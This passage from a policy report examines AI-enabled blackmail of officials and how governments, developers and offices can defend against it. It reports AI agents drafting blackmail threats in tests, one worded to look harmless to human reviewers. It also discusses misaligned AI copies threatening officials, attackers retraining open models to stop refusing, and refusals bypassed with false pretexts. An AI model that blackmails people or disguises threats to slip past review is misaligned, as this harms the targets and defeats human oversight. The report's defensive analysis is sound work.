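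A misaligned AI might find it hard to limit the number of threats. Copies working in separate offices wouldn't know how many officials the others had threatened, so each copy might take what looked like a small risk while the combined risk grew. If a flaw led 100 copies to threaten one official each, and each official had a 5% chance of reporting the threat, the chance of at least one report would be 99.4%.

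## Defences for governments, AI developers and officials

Reports can end a blackmail campaign, but only after the threats have been sent. Governments, AI developers and officials can also act at the earlier steps. No available defence reliably blocks any step, although blocking one would be enough to stop a campaign. Some defences also create new records for an attacker to steal.

### Shorter retention and separate accounts

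Deleting old messages limits what an attacker can search. If an official's private messages disappear after 90 days, someone who copies the account once gets about a fortieth of what ten years of messages would contain. Having less material can also make searches much less effective. In the Reddit test, users who had mentioned fewer films were much harder to match. Deletion is less useful against an intruder who stays in the account and reads new messages as they arrive, and it doesn't remove copies that other people keep.

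Officials can easily set messages to delete automatically, but doing so can deprive the public of a record of what the government did. In April 2025 the US National Archives warned that auto-delete functions could cause the permanent loss of federal records, according to E Pluribus Unum's *U.S. National Archives reminds all officials* (2025). A month earlier, the White House had told staff at the U.S. DOGE Service to preserve all work-related communications in any format. E Pluribus Unum concludes that officials should turn off auto-delete in any app they use for public business.

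Other governments allow more deletion. In a 2026 parliamentary answer, *Ministry of Defence*, the British defence minister Sandher-Jones confirmed that government policy permits disappearing messages. The policy allows officials to use apps such as WhatsApp only in exceptional cases, with care for security and record-keeping. The Cabinet Office has commissioned an independent review of the government's use of these apps and personal email, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Cabinet Office commissions review into Government use of disappearing messages*.

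New South Wales permits disappearing messages only for short-lived or routine exchanges, according to RIMPA's *NSW Clarifies Rules on Disappearing Messages and Record-Keeping* (2026). If officials give advice, instructions or decisions in a chat, someone must create a formal record. The rule's weakness is that the person who should write the record may want to conceal what was said.

These rules all concern public business, so they leave officials free to delete private messages. But that works only if officials keep work and private messages in separate accounts. When an official discusses a contract and an affair in the same chat, the office must keep or delete the whole chat. Separate accounts also limit what an intruder can read with one stolen password, and keep private messages away from an assistant connected to the work account. Officials may not use them consistently, though, because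 a busy minister will often reply from whichever phone is closest.

### Narrower permissions for AI assistants

The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and its foreign partners advise organisations never to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026).

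Taken literally, this advice would rule out connecting an agent to a minister's whole mailbox. But the advice isn't binding, and an assistant has to read mail to sort it. An office that wants this help could still divide the permissions between agents. One agent might see only the calendar, while another reads the past month's mail and drafts replies but cannot send them.

Removing an AI agent's ability to send messages would weaken a threat from the agent itself. It could still threaten its user on the screen, but an official who knew that it could not contact a spouse or a newspaper would have little to fear. No one has tested how much such limits reduce blackmail. The support for them is indirect and comes from the 2025 tests, in which the agents could carry out the threat only because they could both read about the affair and send messages.

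In August, ASD (2026) also advised individuals to have a person review and approve their agents' actions. Such a review should catch a crude threat but might miss a carefully worded one. In the simulation about a board vote, Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted its threat so that outsiders would read it as harmless. A reviewer who approves two hundred messages a day would probably miss a threat like that.

ASD's notice on the May guidance, ASD (2026), adds continuous monitoring to the list. Monitoring can reveal that an agent has started reading old personal mail for no reason, but a log of everything the agent read would be a second copy of the mailbox that hackers could steal, as they stole the OPM background files, a large store of officials' secrets. A safer log would list which messages the agent opened and what it sent, without copying the contents, and the office would delete it after a few months.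 Investigators would then have less evidence if a threat came to light a year later.

### What AI developers can stop

After the extortion campaign of 2025, Anthropic banned the accounts involved and began developing a classifier, a program that sorts activity into categories, to recognise this type of crime. It also worked on a second detection method and gave partners technical indicators, which are traces of an attack, such as server addresses, that other companies can look for and block. Anthropic did not report how much of this activity the new methods catch.

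A refusal can stop an attacker earlier, but only if the model detects what the request is for. The criminal in 2025 claimed to be doing authorised security testing. The researchers who searched the Kennedy files gave the model a false reason, and it refused only about 1.3% of the pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a threat when a user asked for material on a colleague, but ChatGPT refused to help plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister.

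These cases don't give a refusal rate for extortion among today's leading models, and a single rate could mislead. A model might refuse every request for a blackmail letter and still agree to describe everyone an employee writes to, which is all researchers asked for in the Enron test. Lawyers and auditors have good reasons to make the same request. Developers who blocked it would lose honest customers, and a criminal who already had the secret could still write the letter by hand. A more useful test would split an extortion attempt into ordinary-looking tasks and record how far each model went.

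Developers can also look for patterns across a whole account, which reveal more than any one request. But extortionists are rare among users, so this has the same false-alarm problem as a search for secrets. Suppose 100 of a company's 10 million users are extortionists, and its detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one innocent user in a thousand. It would flag 90 extortionists and about 10,000 innocent people. Staff would have to check more than a hundred accounts for each extortionist they found, and would read many innocent people's private conversations.

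None of these safeguards works on a model that attackers run themselves. The developer of an open model publishes the numbers that make it up, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The developer never sees the requests and has no account to ban. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, or to undo training that reduces blackmail in tests. In the 2025 experiments, an open model was already good enough to describe a researcher's photographs, so attackers don't need the best commercial models for every part of the work.

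Shared indicators remain useful against these attackers because they identify the attacker's servers and payment addresses, whichever model wrote the message. Bans and refusals mostly stop criminals who lack the skill or patience to set up their own model. That may be a large share of criminals, but an intelligence service is unlikely to lack either.

### Making disclosure cheaper than compliance

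An official who receives a threat can refuse, comply, or tell their employer and then refuse. The employer has a lot of control over how much the official suffers for reporting the threat.

In the earlier example, exposure would do 100 units of harm, with a 60% chance of exposure if the official refuses and 40% if they comply. Suppose 60 of those units come from losing the job and 40 from harm to the official's family life. Meeting the demand does 15 units of harm, and telling the employer does 10 through embarrassment. If the employer already knows, exposure can do only the 40 units of harm to family life.

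| What the official does | Immediate cost | Expected harm from exposure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and tells nobody | 0 | 60% × 100 = 60 | 60 |
| Complies | 15 | 40% × 100 = 40 | 55 |
| Tells the employer, keeps the job and refuses | 10 | 60% × 40 = 24 | 34 |
| Tells the employer, loses the job and refuses | 70 | 60% × 40 = 24 | 94 |

Telling the employer is by far the best choice for an official who can expect to keep the job, but complying looks much better than telling if the official would lose the job for it.

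US rules on security clearances, which decide who may see classified information, give officials some incentive to disclose conduct that could be used to blackmail them. Under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), hiding conduct that makes someone vulnerable to pressure counts against them. Taking steps to reduce that vulnerability counts in their favour, as does correcting a concealment promptly, before anyone confronts them with the facts. Past sexual behaviour may stop being a concern once it "no longer serves as a basis for coercion", and an arrangement to pay overdue taxes can also help someone's case.

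When a problem emerges with someone who already has a clearance, the officials deciding the case consider whether that person reported it voluntarily and truthfully. They can let the person keep the clearance with a warning, but they also consider suspending it while they decide, and they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. An employee who reports an affair or a gambling debt therefore improves their chances but can't be sure of the result. The guidelines also don't specify whether a blackmailer's letter counts as confronting someone with the facts, which may discourage an official who has just received one from reporting it.

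### How the US government removed its own leverage

For decades the US government gave gay employees a strong reason to hide their sexuality. A 1953 executive order listed "sexual perversion" as grounds for removal from federal service, and agencies used it to classify gay employees as security risks, according to *Security Clearances* (1995), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The rule was supposed to guard against blackmail, but it gave blackmailers much of their leverage because they could threaten to tell the employer.

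In 1975 the Civil Service Commission stopped agencies from denying people jobs because of their sexual orientation, but the guidance on security clearances stayed vague or restrictive until the early 1990s. Under a 1987 Defense Department regulation, gay employees had to tell their relatives and co-workers that they were gay or risk losing their clearance. This removed the secret by forcing on employees the exposure that a blackmailer would have threatened. GAO examined eight revocations from before 1991 and concluded that agencies had acted because the employees concealed their orientation, not because of the orientation itself.

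Agencies began to change their practice around 1991. GAO found no case after that in which an agency denied or revoked a clearance because of sexual orientation, although it acknowledged that some people might not have come forward. In August 1995 President Clinton signed an executive order, The White House's *Access To Classified Information* (1995). It bans discrimination based on sexual orientation in granting clearances and forbids agencies to draw any conclusion about a person's reliability from orientation alone.

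After that, threatening to tell an official's employer was nearly useless, though threatening to tell a hostile family could still work. It is harder to show that the reform prevented any spying. Among the 209 American spies in the study mentioned earlier, coercion played some part for seven of the 68 in the 1947–1979 group, two of the 74 in the 1980s group and two of the 67 after that, so most of the fall came before the reform. The end of the Cold War also removed another means of coercion, threatening relatives in Eastern Europe. GAO cites a 1991 study of 117 spies, six of whom were gay, and fear of exposure was not the motive for any of the six.

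The reform worked without protecting wrongdoers, because the employees had done nothing wrong. A government can extend the same treatment to affairs, old debts and illnesses, but not to bribes. If it promised never to punish an official who reported a threat, a corrupt planning officer could escape prosecution by reporting one, even one sent by a friend at the officer's request. But without that promise, corrupt officials have the most to lose by reporting threats, so they are the easiest to blackmail.

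A narrower offer would protect lawful private conduct completely and treat a prompt report of misconduct as a reason for a lighter penalty. The government could also give officials who had already complied with an extortionist a short period to come forward, while investigators could still undo the decision made under pressure. Some officials facing prison would comply anyway, so disclosure rules work better against threats to expose private conduct, which should matter least to the public, than against threats to expose corruption.

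### Somewhere to report

The Security Executive Agent's *Reporting Requirements for Personnel with Access to Classified Information* (2017) requires Americans with security clearances to report blackmail attempts aimed at obtaining classified information or other information that the law protects from disclosure. They can lose their clearance if they don't. The requirement does not cover demands for cash, a permit or a vote, though another rule or one added by their agency may.

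Neither directive covers members of Congress, Supreme Court justices or federal judges appointed by the president. Legislators are also harder to protect than civil servants because they have no employer who can promise that a secret won't matter. Voters decide whether it matters, and a legislator can't tell them in confidence. If a legislator's confidential report removed only 10 of the 100 units of harm in the example, the leverage would fall from 20 to 18.

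A confidential reporting channel could tell a legislator whether colleagues had received the same threat, preserve the evidence and bring in the police. It should be independent of party leaders, who may want to use a member's secrets for their own purposes. It would also have to answer quickly. A man on Grindr gave William Wragg two minutes to send phone numbers, so an office open only on weekdays would have been of little use to him.

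Such a channel does not need to collect the secret itself. Under the American rules, a report of attempted blackmail includes the date, how the sender made contact, the electronic address and the type of information the sender wanted. It also includes the background and circumstances, which may reveal the secret, but a legislature could make that part optional. A member could then report a threat without confessing to anything, and a thief who broke into the reporting office would find much less to use. However, investigators would lose some clues about where the material came from.

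In the earlier example of a close vote, tripling the share of officials who report extortion cut the attacker's chance of success by more than half. But no one has measured how much a confidential reporting channel changes that share among legislators.

### Linking separate reports

Someone also has to compare the reports that different agencies receive. If five officials, spread at random across 30 agencies, each report a threat to their own agency, the chance that any agency receives at least two of the reports is only about 30%. A single office that received all five could compare the addresses, demands and sources of the material on the first day. This worked for nearly identical emails in Singapore, where one technology agency received the reports.

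Governments could also compare reports with one another. According to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, members of Hong Kong's Legislative Council received similar emails on 23 November 2024, three days before the first ones that Singapore's agencies reported. A shared alert could have warned Singapore's officials before the emails arrived.

The American directive already requires agencies to centralise reports where practicable and to share relevant ones with security, counterintelligence and law-enforcement officials. Pooling reports costs little money, but the pooled reports would also list officials under pressure, and an attacker who read them would know which targets had reported. The central office could reduce this risk by working mostly from payment addresses and the technical details of each message, leaving names and circumstances with the agency that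 took the report. But this would make individually worded threats harder to link, because the circumstances may be all they have in common.

### When the sender is an AI agent

The blackmail statutes described earlier apply to people, and an AI agent is not a person in law, so a prosecutor has to look for someone behind it. If the operator told the agent to extort an official, the case is fairly simple, because the operator used software to make a demand as another blackmailer would use the post. The gaps over votes and rulings remain whether a person or an AI agent sends the demand.

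Prosecuting the operator is much harder if they gave the agent only general instructions, as MJ Rathbun's operator claims to have done. An operator who never knew of the threat would lack the intention that blackmail law in England and Wales requires. Prosecutors would need logs or messages showing that the operator approved the threat, or learned of it and let the agent continue. If nobody intended the threat, a court may have no one to convict, even though the official is under the same pressure. The official might still be able to sue the operator for negligence, but a lawsuit would probably make the secret public.

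Police who receive a report can't know at first which of these cases they have, or whether a person is only pretending to be an AI, but they can start work before they find out. The email provider, the hosting company and the model's developer may each be able to cut the agent off before anyone identifies its operator. That would stop the agent from sending more threats through those services, but it would not recover copies of the material, and it would not work against an open model running on a private computer.

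When the agent is an office's own assistant, the government is the operator, and prosecution is unlikely to help. The office has to switch the agent off, keep its logs and find out whether copies elsewhere have sent threats. Any employee should be able to start this process without first explaining what the agent found.
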